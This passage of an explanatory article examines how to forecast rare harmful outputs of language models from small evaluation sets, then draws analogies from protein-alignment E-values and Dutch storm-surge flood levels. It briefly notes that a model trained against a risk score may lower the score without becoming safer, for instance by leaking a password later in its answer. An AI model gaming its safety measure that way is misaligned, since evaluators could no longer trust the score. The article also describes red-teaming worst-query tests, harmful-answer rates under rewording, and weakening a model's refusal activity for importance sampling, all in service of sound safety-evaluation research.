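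Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line on real prompts, using 85,601 distinct messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with evaluation sets of 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The smallest and largest of these ratios both came from Google's Gemma 3 family, and the errors showed no steady trend with model size.

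This test is harsh because ten points out of 44 are the top 23 per cent of the sample, too large a share to represent the tail well, and because reporting each model's worst deployment size exaggerates the typical error. Larger evaluation sets were tested with a similar offensive-word score on one small model, with deployment sets always ten times the size of the evaluation set. On average, the forecasts were 2.5 tail scales too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, 0.35 too high with 5,000 and 3.4 too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores approach an upper limit and the line continues above it, though their checks could not confirm this. Since the error changed sign as the evaluation set grew, no fixed correction would have worked at all three sizes.

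Their own remedy changes the model instead of the forecaster. They fine-tune the model on many simulated pairs of evaluation and deployment sets, using the forecast error as the training loss. In the password game this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version designed to leave the model almost unchanged cut the squared error by a factor of about three on the toxic WildChat prompts. The training has to include the rare kinds of query, so it doesn't help with a kind that nobody has thought of. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer.

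### Ten points and a long line

The ten highest scores are the top 1 per cent of an evaluation set of 1,000 queries but the top 10 per cent of a set of 100. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, the tail scale at the edge of the top 10 per cent would be 1.5 times as large as at the edge of the top 1 per cent. A line fitted to the smaller set would therefore have a much worse slope, even without sampling error. Jones and colleagues propose modelling whether an evaluation set captures the tail, and testing for each forecast which of the three extreme-value distributions fits best. Ten points are too few for that test to have much power, as the standard errors in the section on fitting imply.

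The published forecasts also lack uncertainty intervals, and such intervals would be wide. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, for an exactly exponential tail, a ten-point forecast from 44 queries to 891 has a root-mean-square error of 3.2 tail scales. At the worked example's tail scale of 0.45, an error of that size would turn a true elicitation probability of 0.01 into a forecast of 0.34. Better use of the same ten scores could at most halve the mean squared error.

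The overestimates in the red-teaming experiment grew with the length of the forecast, and Jones and colleagues do not identify the cause. A tail that bends downwards, like the normal distribution's, would produce this pattern, and so would noise in the estimated slope. The forecast divides by that slope, so underestimating its steepness raises the forecast more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, and the imbalance grows with the distance extrapolated.

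Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the size of the second effect for an exponential tail, including the contribution of the plotting positions. With ten points and an extrapolation factor of 20, the average forecast equals the expected highest score of a deployment 2.8 times the intended size. The multiple rises to 4.6 at a factor of 100 and, by their formula, to nearly ten at a factor of 1,000. Different plotting positions can remove this bias, but curvature would remain.

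The tests stop at deployments about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues point out that checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating billions of queries, and admit that their test deployments are small enough to serve as evaluation sets themselves. They argue that reaching real deployments takes only slightly more extrapolation on a log–log plot, but the step is larger than it looks on that plot. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million, compared with 90 in their longest worst-query test from 1,000 queries. The error from curvature grows with the square of the factor's logarithm, so if the curvature stayed the same, the error would be about nine times as large as in that test.

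### What the scores measure

Most of the results concern the probability of one fixed sentence. That probability can be tiny even if the model often explains the same thing in other words, so a safety measure that changes the model's phrasing could lower it without reducing the harm.

Even the test with sampled answers, which looks for the keyword anywhere in an answer, misclassifies some of them. It counts a refusal that mentions the keyword as a success for the attacker, and correct instructions that avoid the word as a failure. The targets also aren't equally dangerous. One of the 19 questions asks which strain of anthrax a Japanese cult used, a matter of historical record. Jones and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their multiple-choice questions, because a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in an open-ended situation.

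Sampling also limits which scores are usable. With 100 answers per query, the smallest non-zero estimate of the elicitation probability is 0.01, and with 500 it is 0.002. A query that never produces the behaviour has an estimated probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, so it cannot be plotted. The analyst therefore needs ten queries with at least one success each. Estimates near the bottom of the range come in coarse steps, so several of the ten points may be tied.

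Choosing the ten highest estimates adds a further bias, because it favours queries whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of exactly 0.01, and a tester samples 100 answers to each. By chance, three or four queries will have five or more successes, and the rest of the top ten will typically have four. With three estimates at 0.05 and seven at 0.04, the least-squares line forecasts a probability of about 0.1 for the 1-in-100,000 query. The true value is still 0.01, since the estimates differ only because of sampling noise.

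Checking the forecast against other queries would not fully expose this error if their probabilities were also estimated from 100 answers each, as they were for many topics in the sampled-answer test. The highest estimate in the deployment set would then be too high for the same reason. A cleaner check would select the top queries and then re-estimate their probabilities from new answers.

### Importance sampling

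Angell and colleagues address the amount of computation that sampling requires. They first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behaviour, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 per cent.

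They then applied *importance sampling*, drawing the answers from an unsafe version of each model. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe model gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

elicitation probability = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over answers drawn from the unsafe model.

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model gives each of those harmful answers 1,000 times as often. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones, but 500 from the unsafe model would contain about 50. Giving each of those a weight of 1/1,000 recovers the original model's probability of a harmful answer.

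To build the unsafe model, Angell and colleagues weaken a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. They then blend the resulting model with the original, because a few answers with very large weights can dominate the average if the two models differ too much. The comparison that found a 10- to 20-fold saving in samples excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced nothing harmful, so it does not validate the smallest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and depends on an automated judge to recognize harm.

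The estimated risk of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 estimates can introduce the selection bias described above, but direct sampling confirmed the overall pattern. When sampled 100 times per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and to 61 per cent of their worst rewordings. An evaluation set with only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the variation in risk.

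Angell and colleagues also made a forecast. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, 30 per cent for evaluation and 70 per cent for deployment, and estimated the probability that the worst of n deployment queries would exceed a threshold τ:

1 − (share of evaluation queries at or below τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts agreed well with the results, but they do not test the straight-line extrapolation. The formula uses the observed distribution of the evaluation estimates with no fitted tail, so it assigns zero probability to any value above the highest in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

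The two sets were also closely related. The paper describes no grouping by original request, and if the split was purely random, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request fell in the same set was about 1 in 7,500. Nearly every request in the deployment set would then have had other rewordings of the same original in the evaluation set. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but provides little evidence about new requests.

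### Other ways to reach rare events

Wu and Hilton's earlier work compared several methods on small models whose true probabilities were known. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the two main approaches. The first applied importance sampling to inputs, searching for text that makes the model choose a given token. For the rarest tokens, it often found no such text and returned zero. The second split the model's internal activations into two components and recombined them as if they were independent, turning n observed activations into n² artificial ones. It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability of rare events because the components are not independent.

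Zeros also complicated the comparison between methods, because Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite when the estimate is zero. They first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own estimator often did best when the two counted about equally, but the older recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it is biased upward.

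The same consideration applies to the Gumbel-tail method, whose forecasts for dangerous substances also tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that this overestimate is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the extrapolation factor and the shape of the tail. They would prefer an accurate forecast to which the developer adds a deliberate margin.

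*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the probability of rare events, but does so in stages. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and generates variations that are at least as severe. Repeating this breaks a one-in-a-million event into, for example, six successive one-in-ten events. The researchers estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use. Angell and colleagues describe related work by Dorman and colleagues (2026), who find rare outputs using Markov chain Monte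 Carlo, a method that moves step by step from one sample to the next. Dorman and colleagues' experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories.

These methods produce the rare event and then correct for having produced it, whereas the Gumbel-tail method forecasts it from milder cases. Schwarzer and Niekum see forecasting as the safer choice for severe failures, because causing many of them could be dangerous even in a test. Laboratories also need a method for behaviours too rare to count directly. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI estimates how common undesired behaviours are by running models on conversations like those in deployment, but these estimates become less precise when a behaviour is rare enough.

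### Judging a tail forecast

Forecasters usually compare probability forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports the true distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a 2019 proof that no such rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Suppose we replace everything beyond a perfect forecast's one-in-a-billion level with a much heavier tail. The two forecasts differ for only one observation in a billion, so their expected scores can be almost equal, and moving the change further out makes the difference in scores as small as we like. Allen and colleagues show that neither combining several scoring rules nor giving extra weight to extreme outcomes solves the problem.

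The log errors in the language-model tests are similarly limited, because they compare forecasts with the highest values in deployment sets of at most 90,000 queries. Two tails that agree up to that point would get the same errors.

Allen and colleagues propose two checks that test the tail directly. The first is whether observations exceed a high threshold as often as forecast. If the forecast implies that 20 of 100,000 queries will exceed it, about 20 should. The second is whether they exceed it by the amounts forecast. For an exponential tail with scale β, the forecast probability of an excess no larger than y is 1 − e^(−y/β). These probabilities, calculated for each observed excess, should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0, β is too large, and if they cluster near 1, it is too small. A forecast that passes both checks as the threshold rises towards the top of the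 range is *tail calibrated*.

In general, neither check is enough alone. A forecast that halves every tail probability gets the sizes of the excesses right but predicts half as many exceedances as occur. If a developer makes a separate forecast for each of many topics and accidentally shuffles them, the total number of exceedances could still be right, but the excesses would be far larger than forecast on the topics with the heaviest tails. For a single fixed forecast, the first check is sufficient if it holds at every high threshold.

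Tail calibration, however, is defined in the limit of increasingly high thresholds, while a real test needs enough observations above its threshold. A deployment set of 90,000 queries should contain about 18 above the 1-in-5,000 level, which is enough for a rough check at that level but provides no direct evidence about the one-in-a-billion query.

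## Sequence-alignment scores: a tail measured far beyond the fitted range

Nobody has measured language-model misbehavior that occurs once in a billion queries. Biologists face a similar extrapolation problem when they compare protein sequences, but researchers have found a way to measure the tail of the alignment-score distribution directly, down to probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and to see where the straight line becomes inaccurate.

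A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. To learn what a new protein does, they search a database for similar strings, because similar proteins often share an ancestor and a function. The search program, usually BLAST, aligns a stretch of the new sequence (the query) with a stretch of each database sequence. It adds points for pairs of letters that match or often replace each other in evolution, and subtracts points for unlikely pairs and gaps. The alignment score is the highest total any such alignment can reach. Unrelated sequences sometimes score well by luck, so biologists need to know how often chance alone would produce a score that high.

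Biologists usually fit a Gumbel distribution to many simulated scores, rather than a least-squares line to the top k scores. The Gumbel distribution has the same straight upper tail.

### The Karlin–Altschul formula

Karlin and Altschul (1990), in *Methods for assessing the statistical significance of molecular sequence features*, gave the distribution of the score for two random sequences of lengths m and n, aligned without gaps:

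Pr(score ≥ x) ≈ 1 − exp(−K·m·n·e^(−λx)).

This is a Gumbel distribution with location log(Kmn)/λ and scale 1/λ, so its log survival function approaches a line of slope −λ far out in the tail.

The Gumbel form arises because the score is a maximum over many starting points. Karlin and Altschul require the average pair score to be negative and at least one pair to score above zero. A running total of pair scores along two aligned sequences therefore drifts downwards but occasionally climbs, and the chance that a climb reaches x shrinks in proportion to e^(−λx). A climb can begin at about mn places. The constant K reduces this number because alignments from neighbouring starting points overlap. The number of separate climbs that reach x has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean Kmn·e^(−λx), and the score stays below x only if no climb reaches x.

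The scoring system and the letter frequencies determine λ. It is the only positive solution of

Σ pᵢ·pⱼ·e^(λsᵢⱼ) = 1,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the frequencies of two letters and sᵢⱼ is the score for pairing them. For example, take DNA with four equally common letters, one point for a match and minus three for a mismatch. The equation becomes ¼e^λ + ¾e^(−3λ) = 1, which gives λ = 1.37. Each extra point divides the probability by 3.9, close to the factor of four for one more matching letter.

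For a database search, n is the total number of letters in the database, and the Poisson mean Kmn·e^(−λx) is the *E-value*, the number of alignments scoring at least x expected by chance. With a common protein scoring system, K is 0.041 and λ is 0.267. If a query has 100 letters and the database has 80 million, a score of 65 has an E-value of about 10, a score of 80 has 0.17 and a score of 100 has 0.0008. The probability of at least one such alignment is 1 − e^(−E). *Pairwise statistical significance of local sequence alignment using multiple parameter sets* (2009) notes that this is almost the same as E when E is below 0.01.

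For two sequences, the result requires similar letter frequencies and lengths that grow at about the same rate. Otherwise, according to Karlin and Altschul, the formula overestimates the probability of high scores. *Compound Poisson approximation for regularly varying fields with application to sequence alignment* (2018) credits Dembo, Karlin and Zeitouni with establishing the Gumbel limit for this gapless case in 1994.

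Evolution also inserts and deletes letters, so useful alignments need gaps. No comparable theorem exists for gapped alignments. Wolfsheimer, Burghardt and Hartmann (2007), in *Local sequence alignments statistics*, describe how Altschul and Gish used simulation instead in 1996. They aligned random sequences with gaps, fitted a Gumbel distribution to the scores and found that it fit well at the probabilities they could reach. BLAST stores values of K and λ calculated in advance for the few scoring systems in common use. The approach works only if gap penalties are high enough. With low penalties, the best alignment spreads across the whole of both sequences, and its score grows in proportion to their length rather than to the logarithm of their length.

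An ordinary simulation of a million random pairs can measure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵. In a database of 200,000 sequences, an E-value of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each pair, and the scores of closely related proteins are rarer by tens of orders of magnitude. Almost every convincing E-value for a gapped alignment is therefore an extrapolation.

### Simulating scores too rare to sample

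A computer aligning a million random pairs of sequences per second would need 10³⁴ seconds, on average, to generate one event of probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Hartmann (2002), in *Sampling rare events*, reached probabilities that small with a form of importance sampling borrowed from statistical physics. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling for language models.

The simulation starts with a pair of sequences and repeatedly proposes changing one random letter. It always accepts a change that raises the alignment score or leaves it the same. If the change lowers the score by d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T). Hartmann calls T the temperature because the score behaves like negative energy in a physical system. At infinite temperature the simulation accepts every change and reproduces ordinary random sampling, while at low temperatures it mostly samples high-scoring pairs.

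After the simulation has run long enough, it visits each pair with its ordinary probability multiplied by e^(S/T)/Z, where S is the score and Z is a constant. Dividing by that factor recovers the true probability:

true probability of score S = simulated frequency of S × Z × e^(−S/T).

Hartmann finds Z by matching the corrected frequencies to those from a higher temperature over the scores that both cover. Linking several temperatures this way covers the range from ordinary scores to extremely rare ones. The simulations run in parallel and sometimes exchange sequences between neighbouring temperatures, which helps keep the low-temperature simulations from getting stuck on particular sequence pairs.

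Hartmann checked that the runs were long enough by starting some from random pairs of sequences and others from identical pairs, and waiting until their average scores agreed. He also tested the method on a case with a known answer. Two random DNA sequences of 20 letters reach the maximum score of 20 only if they are identical, which has probability 0.25²⁰, or 9.09 × 10⁻¹³. The simulation gave 9.13 × 10⁻¹³, which matches the exact value within the margin of error.

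He then applied the method to gapped alignments of protein sequences 40 to 400 letters long. Wolfsheimer and colleagues extended the work to two standard scoring matrices and a range of gap penalties, and measured probabilities down to about 10⁻⁶⁰.

### The size and cause of the bend

In both studies the log survival function bends downwards: very high scores are rarer than the Gumbel distribution implies. The researchers describe the bend by adding a quadratic term to the exponent:

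P(s) = λ·exp(−λ(s − s₀) − λ₂(s − s₀)² − e^(−λ(s − s₀))).

P(s) is the probability of the score s, and s₀ is the most common score. When λ₂ = 0, the formula is the ordinary Gumbel density. A positive λ₂ lowers the log probability below the straight line by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from s₀.

For each length, Hartmann published a plain Gumbel fit to the low scores and a fit of the corrected formula to the wider range. An analyst with ordinary data would have extrapolated the plain fit, so the difference between the two approximates the extrapolation error.

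| Probability on the straight line | Times too high, 40-letter sequences | Times too high, 400-letter sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | about 6 | about 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 50,000 | about 2 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | about 10¹² | about 8 |

For the longer sequences, the line is still within a factor of about two of the measured tail some 15 orders of magnitude beyond what ordinary sampling can reach. For the short sequences, it is already several times too high at 10⁻¹⁰.

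Even the larger bend would be almost impossible to detect in ordinary data. For sequences of 40 letters, the local shape parameter at a probability of 10⁻⁵ is only about −0.011. Distinguishing that from zero by two standard errors would take about 30,000 scores above that level, which requires about three billion random pairs. An analyst could therefore have a large sample, a good fit and a standard test result in favour of an exponential tail, and still be wrong by orders of magnitude further into the tail.

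Hartmann attributes the bend to the ends of the sequences. A very high score needs a long alignment, which would run out of letters if it began near the end of either sequence, so higher scores have fewer possible starting points. The bend is weaker in longer sequences, which supports this explanation. With the lowest gap penalties in the main study by Wolfsheimer and colleagues, λ₂ falls from 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 40 letters to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 400 and 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ at 800. Alignments without gaps show no measurable bend above 200 letters.

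The bend is consistent with the Gumbel limit, which applies as sequence length goes to infinity. At any fixed length there is a highest possible score, so the line must eventually fail. Wolfsheimer and colleagues take the decline in λ₂ as evidence that gapped scores also become Gumbel-distributed for infinitely long sequences, although they call their extrapolation to that limit heuristic.

Like the straight line it replaced, the quadratic correction does not describe the whole tail. Fieth and Hartmann (2015), in *Score distributions of gapped multiple sequence alignments down to the low-probability tail*, measured probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for alignments of two and three sequences. They confirmed that the tail bends away from the straight line, but for pairs the fitted values of λ and λ₂ kept changing as they widened the range of scores.

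They also fitted the corrected formula to only part of the tail, using scores with probabilities above 10⁻¹⁰ for three sequences of 40 letters. Ordinary sampling would need more than ten billion samples to cover that range. The fit overestimated λ₂ and gave far-tail probabilities that were much too low. The penultimate approximation makes the same kind of error on the normal distribution.

A better way to extrapolate was to predict the tail for one sequence length from the curve measured for another. When Fieth and Hartmann divided each score by the maximum possible score, and each log probability by its value at that maximum, the curves for different lengths nearly coincided at low probabilities. The tail must still be measured when the number of sequences changes, because the curve bends more strongly for alignments of three sequences than for pairs.

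### Effects on reported significance

The line overstates the probability of high scores, so it makes a match look less significant than it is. A biologist who relies on it may miss distantly related sequences, but the bend will not lead them to accept more false matches.

Wolfsheimer and colleagues argue that the effect is large enough to matter in practice. For a query of 100 letters and a database of 210,623 proteins, the BLAST formula gives an E-value of 10 at a score of 64.8, while their simulated distribution gives it at a score of 54. They conclude that many matches scoring between those values are significant after all.

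The quadratic bend accounts for little of that difference, moving the cut-off by only about one point in Hartmann's fit for 100-letter sequences. The BLAST figure assumes database sequences averaging about 380 letters, whereas both sequences in each simulated pair had 100. Using 100 letters for both lowers the formula's cut-off to about 60. The rest of the difference reflects the other fitted parameters, which also change when sequences are short. The comparison also omits a correction for sequence ends that BLAST already made.

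That correction was unreliable for short sequences. BLAST estimated the average alignment length needed to reach a given score and subtracted it from both sequence lengths. If reaching a score takes 50 letters on average, two sequences of 100 letters offer about 50 × 50 starting points instead of 100 × 100, so the probability falls to a quarter. When the required length exceeded the sequence length, the corrected length would have been negative, so BLAST replaced it with an arbitrary value, usually 1. According to Park, Sheetlin and colleagues (2012), in *New finite-size correction for local alignment score distributions*, this could understate the significance of a match by many orders of magnitude.

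Their replacement treats the required length as random and averages the number of possible starting points over that length's distribution. Higher scores require longer alignments, which have fewer possible starting points, so the bend in the tail has a physical basis and is not a fitted curve. Park and colleagues compared both corrections with Hartmann's rare-event probabilities and found the new one more accurate at low probabilities, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

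They also tested whether users would find more related proteins, using a database in which the relationships are known. A standard measure of search accuracy improved by 2 per cent on the full database and by 13 per cent on the shortest quarter of its sequences, those under 95 letters. About 11 per cent of the proteins in BLAST's default database were that short. The improvement is therefore small for most searches but useful for short proteins and fragments.

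The new correction became the default for BLAST's protein comparisons. *iBLAST* (2021) lists three BLAST programs that use it and two, including the one for comparing DNA with DNA, that still use the older length adjustment. According to *The sequence alignment problem* (2026), such tools still rely mainly on Karlin–Altschul E-values for their statistics. Wolfsheimer, Herms and colleagues (2011) continued the research on rare-event simulation in *Accurate statistics for local sequence alignment with position-dependent scoring by rare-event sampling*, applying it to scoring systems that vary along the sequence.

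The bend in the tail hardly affects the decision for a strong match between proteins of ordinary length, since an E-value of 10⁻³⁵ leads to the same conclusion as one of 10⁻³⁰. The random model is a more serious concern, because real proteins contain repeats and stretches dominated by a few amino acids, which can produce high scores between unrelated sequences. This makes matches look more significant than they are, even when the tail for random sequences is accurate.

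### A slope fixed by theory

Profile searches cannot rely on a slope stored in advance. A *profile* describes a family of related proteins and has its own scores and gap penalties at every position, so each profile needs its own λ. Estimating λ by simulation is slow. *A Probabilistic Model of Local Sequence Alignment That Simplifies Statistical Significance Estimation* (Eddy, 2008) proposes predicting the slope from theory and fitting only the location of the line. Eddy developed the method for version 3 of HMMER, a program that searches with profiles.

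The prediction depends on how HMMER calculates scores. HMMER divides the probability of a sequence under a model of the protein family by its probability under a random model, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. A score of 10 bits means that the sequence is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable under the family model as under the random model. Eddy conjectured that λ for such scores is always log 2, or 0.6931, which would mean that each extra bit halves the probability of reaching the score by chance.

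For alignments without gaps, this follows from Karlin and Altschul's equation. If qᵢⱼ is the frequency of a pair of letters in true alignments, the pair's score in bits is sᵢⱼ = log₂(qᵢⱼ/(pᵢpⱼ)). Setting λ = log 2 turns e^(λsᵢⱼ) into qᵢⱼ/(pᵢpⱼ), so the left-hand side of the equation becomes the sum of all the qᵢⱼ, which is 1.

There is no proof for alignments with gaps, but a general result about probability ratios supports the conjecture. The ratio averages 1 over random sequences, so the probability that it reaches 2^t is at most 2^(−t). This limit applies to what Eddy calls Forward scores, which add up the probabilities of all possible alignments. It suggests that their tail can't be heavier than an exponential with slope −log 2. For Viterbi scores, which use only the best alignment, he relied on Ralf Bundschuh's earlier conjecture about gapped alignments.

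Scores from the existing version of HMMER did not fit the prediction well. Across 9,318 profiles from Pfam, a database of protein families, the fitted λ averaged 0.668 and ranged from 0.517 to 1.337. Eddy suspected that HMMER's rules for where an alignment could begin and end were distorting the scores. He changed the model so that every stretch of the profile was equally likely to be aligned, and scored 100,000 random sequences of 400 letters against each profile.

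The fitted λ for Viterbi scores now averaged 0.6928, almost exactly the predicted value. Its standard deviation between profiles was 0.0114, still about six times what sampling error alone would produce. Eddy examined the profiles with the most extreme estimates, using 100 million random sequences for each. The lowest estimates came from families whose members were nearly identical, which made the scores rise in steps and distorted the fit. The predicted slope seemed more accurate than the fitted one for these families. The highest estimates came from very short profiles, including one with only nine positions, where the tail really was steeper because of the sequence ends.

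For Forward scores, Eddy fitted an exponential tail to the top 0.1 per cent, and λ averaged 0.6993. The estimates approached the predicted value, log 2, as he moved further into the tail. He could not explain why λ for one profile remained 3.5 per cent below the prediction even in a larger simulation.

To allow for short profiles, he added an empirical correction:

λ = log 2 + 1.44/(N·h),

where N is the number of positions in the profile and h measures how much information each position carries, in bits. For a typical profile with N = 140 and h = 1.8, this adds less than 1 per cent to the slope. For nine positions with the same h, it adds 13 per cent. Eddy calls for a better theoretical account, and his correction makes the line steeper without bending it.

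Much less data is needed when the slope is known. Biologists usually want λ to within 3 per cent, because at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ an error of that size changes the estimate by a factor of four. The mean-excess estimator would need about 1,100 top scores for each profile to reach that precision. With the slope fixed, Eddy needed only 200 random sequences to locate the line for Viterbi scores to within about 0.1 bits, an error of 7 per cent in the E-value. Jones and colleagues have no theory that fixes the slope for elicitation scores, so they must estimate both slope and location from ten points.

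Eddy tested the complete procedure by searching for each profile among 100,000 random sequences. The best match should have an E-value of about 1, the tenth-best about 10, and so on. The average E-values followed this pattern closely, and most of the remaining errors were cautious.

The agreement does not extend to every probabilistic alignment method. When Eddy required alignments to cover the whole profile, the scores approached the predicted slope only for the smallest profiles, the longest target sequences and the most extreme tails. His largest simulations used 100 million sequences per profile, so they support the predicted slope only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁸, well short of the range where Hartmann measured the bend.

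## Dutch storm surges: from decades of records to a 10,000-year flood level

Unlike Hartmann, who could simulate alignment scores of almost any rarity, Dutch planners in the 1950s had only about 70 years of North Sea tide measurements. They wanted to know the sea level that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. They extended a straight line on logarithmic paper and got about 5 metres, which became a basis for the country's sea defences. They estimated the slope with the mean-excess estimator instead of least squares, but the line describes the same exponential tail.

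### Wemelsfelder's line and the 1953 flood

Dutch engineers used to set the height of a dike by the highest flood on record, usually adding about a metre. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder argued that higher floods would also occur, and that each flood level had its own long-run frequency. He counted how many high tides a year exceeded each level at Hook of Holland, on the coast west of Rotterdam, from 1888 to 1937. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against level, the counts lay close to a straight line except at the lowest levels.

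On 1 February 1953 a storm surge raised the sea at Hook of Holland to 3.85 metres above the Dutch datum, roughly mean sea level. The previous record, from 1894, was 3.28 metres. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) reports that the flood killed more than 1,800 people, breached dikes in 67 places and caused losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government appointed the Delta Committee to prevent another such disaster, and the committee asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how often extremely high water would occur. David van Dantzig, a mathematician there, led the work.

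### Choosing the storms

The simplest approach was to fit a line to all the high tides, about 49,000 between 1888 and 1956. On that line, the level rises by about 0.55 metres for each tenfold drop in frequency, and the 1-in-10,000 level is about 4.4 metres. In *Rapport Deltacommissie, Bijdragen II*, Van Dantzig, Hemelrijk and colleagues (1960) rejected this line because the data mix different kinds of weather. Summer tides never reach dangerous levels, but there are enough of them to make the line too steep. When the researchers compared the line with the highest tide of each year, the lower yearly maxima fell below it and the higher ones above it.

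They therefore narrowed the data in three steps. First, they kept only November, December and January. They then kept only the highest tide from each storm, because successive high tides in one storm are not independent. Finally, C. J. van der Ham of the Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, selected storms by their tracks. He had found 47 low-pressure systems that raised the water at nearby Hellevoetsluis by more than 1.6 metres, and all but one had crossed the same band of the North Sea. He kept the storms that stayed within that band and raised the water at Hook of Holland by more than half a metre.

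This left 332 storms from 63 winters, with the war years missing because there were no usable weather maps for them. The researchers made one exception, for the flood of 1 February 1953, which fell a day outside the chosen months, because it was the reason for the study. Including an event for that reason can bias a forecast upwards, but leaving this flood out lowers the forecast by only about 11 centimetres.

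The selection also leaves out some dangerous storms, such as one in March 1906 that raised the water to 2.97 metres. The yearly maxima, which include such storms, closely follow the slope of the new line but differ from it in height by about 10 centimetres. Van Dantzig and his colleagues considered that difference unimportant.

### The 5-metre level

Above 1.70 metres, the selected storms follow a nearly straight line. The calculation takes four steps:

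1. In 63 winters, 166 selected storms reached 1.70 metres or more, which is 2.63 a year.
2. They exceeded 1.70 metres by 0.337 metres on average. This is the tail scale, so a level has to rise by 0.776 metres to become ten times rarer.
3. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year is 26,300 times lower than 2.63 a year, or 4.42 factors of ten.
4. The level is therefore 1.70 + 4.42 × 0.776 = 5.13 metres.

The highest of the selected storms has a frequency of about once in 63 years, so reaching the 10,000-year level means extrapolating by a factor of about 160. The Delta Committee adopted 5.00 metres as its *basic level* for Hook of Holland. The government's tidal-water service (Dienst Getijdewateren, 1993) explains that the committee also set basic levels for many other gauges, along with separate design levels for strengthening the dikes. Most of the other gauges had records too short to extrapolate,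 so the committee derived their basic levels from the one at Hook of Holland.

Fitting the line to selected storms instead of all tides raised the forecast by about three-quarters of a metre. It also raised the estimated chance of a 5-metre flood about 20-fold, from 7 in a million to 150 in a million a year. The all-tides line was based on far more data and looked just as straight over much of its range, so the improvement came from knowing which storms cause floods.

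On the selected-storm line, the probability of reaching the 1953 level is 0.0045 a year, or about 1 in 220. Van Dantzig and colleagues also warned against assuming that the next record would be only slightly higher. In an exponential tail, the amount by which a new record exceeds the old one does not depend on the old one's height. If a flood passes 3.85 metres, there is a 23 per cent chance that it will exceed that level by at least half a metre.

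The choice of threshold changes the forecast by up to 0.7 metres. The next table shows some of the published fits.

| Threshold (metres) | Storms at or above it | Rise per tenfold rarer event (metres) | 1-in-10,000 level (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 257 | 0.881 | 5.56 |
| 1.70 | 166 | 0.776 | 5.13 |
| 2.00 | 71 | 0.725 | 4.94 |
| 2.10 | 53 | 0.700 | 4.85 |
| 2.40 | 18 | 0.908 | 5.54 |
| 2.60 | 13 | 0.699 | 4.92 |

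Sampling error adds further uncertainty. For the threshold of 1.70 metres, the upper confidence limit for the 10,000-year flood level is 5.62 metres at 95 per cent and 5.83 metres at 99 per cent. Both limits depend on the assumption that the tail is exactly exponential.

The researchers also considered a lognormal tail, cut off at the threshold. They proved that it can come arbitrarily close to an exponential, so no finite sample can rule it out, and concluded that the choice would make hardly any difference up to 6 metres. But in their own illustration, the gap widens with height. One of their lognormal curves gives a 5.3 per cent chance that a value lies more than a metre above the threshold, against 5.0 per cent for the exponential. With 166 storms, the expected numbers of exceedances are 8.8 and 8.3, too close to tell apart. At 3.5 metres above the threshold, the lognormal probability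 is 2.6 times the exponential one. At Hook of Holland, a factor of that size corresponds to about 0.3 metres of dike height.

### Weighing dikes against floods

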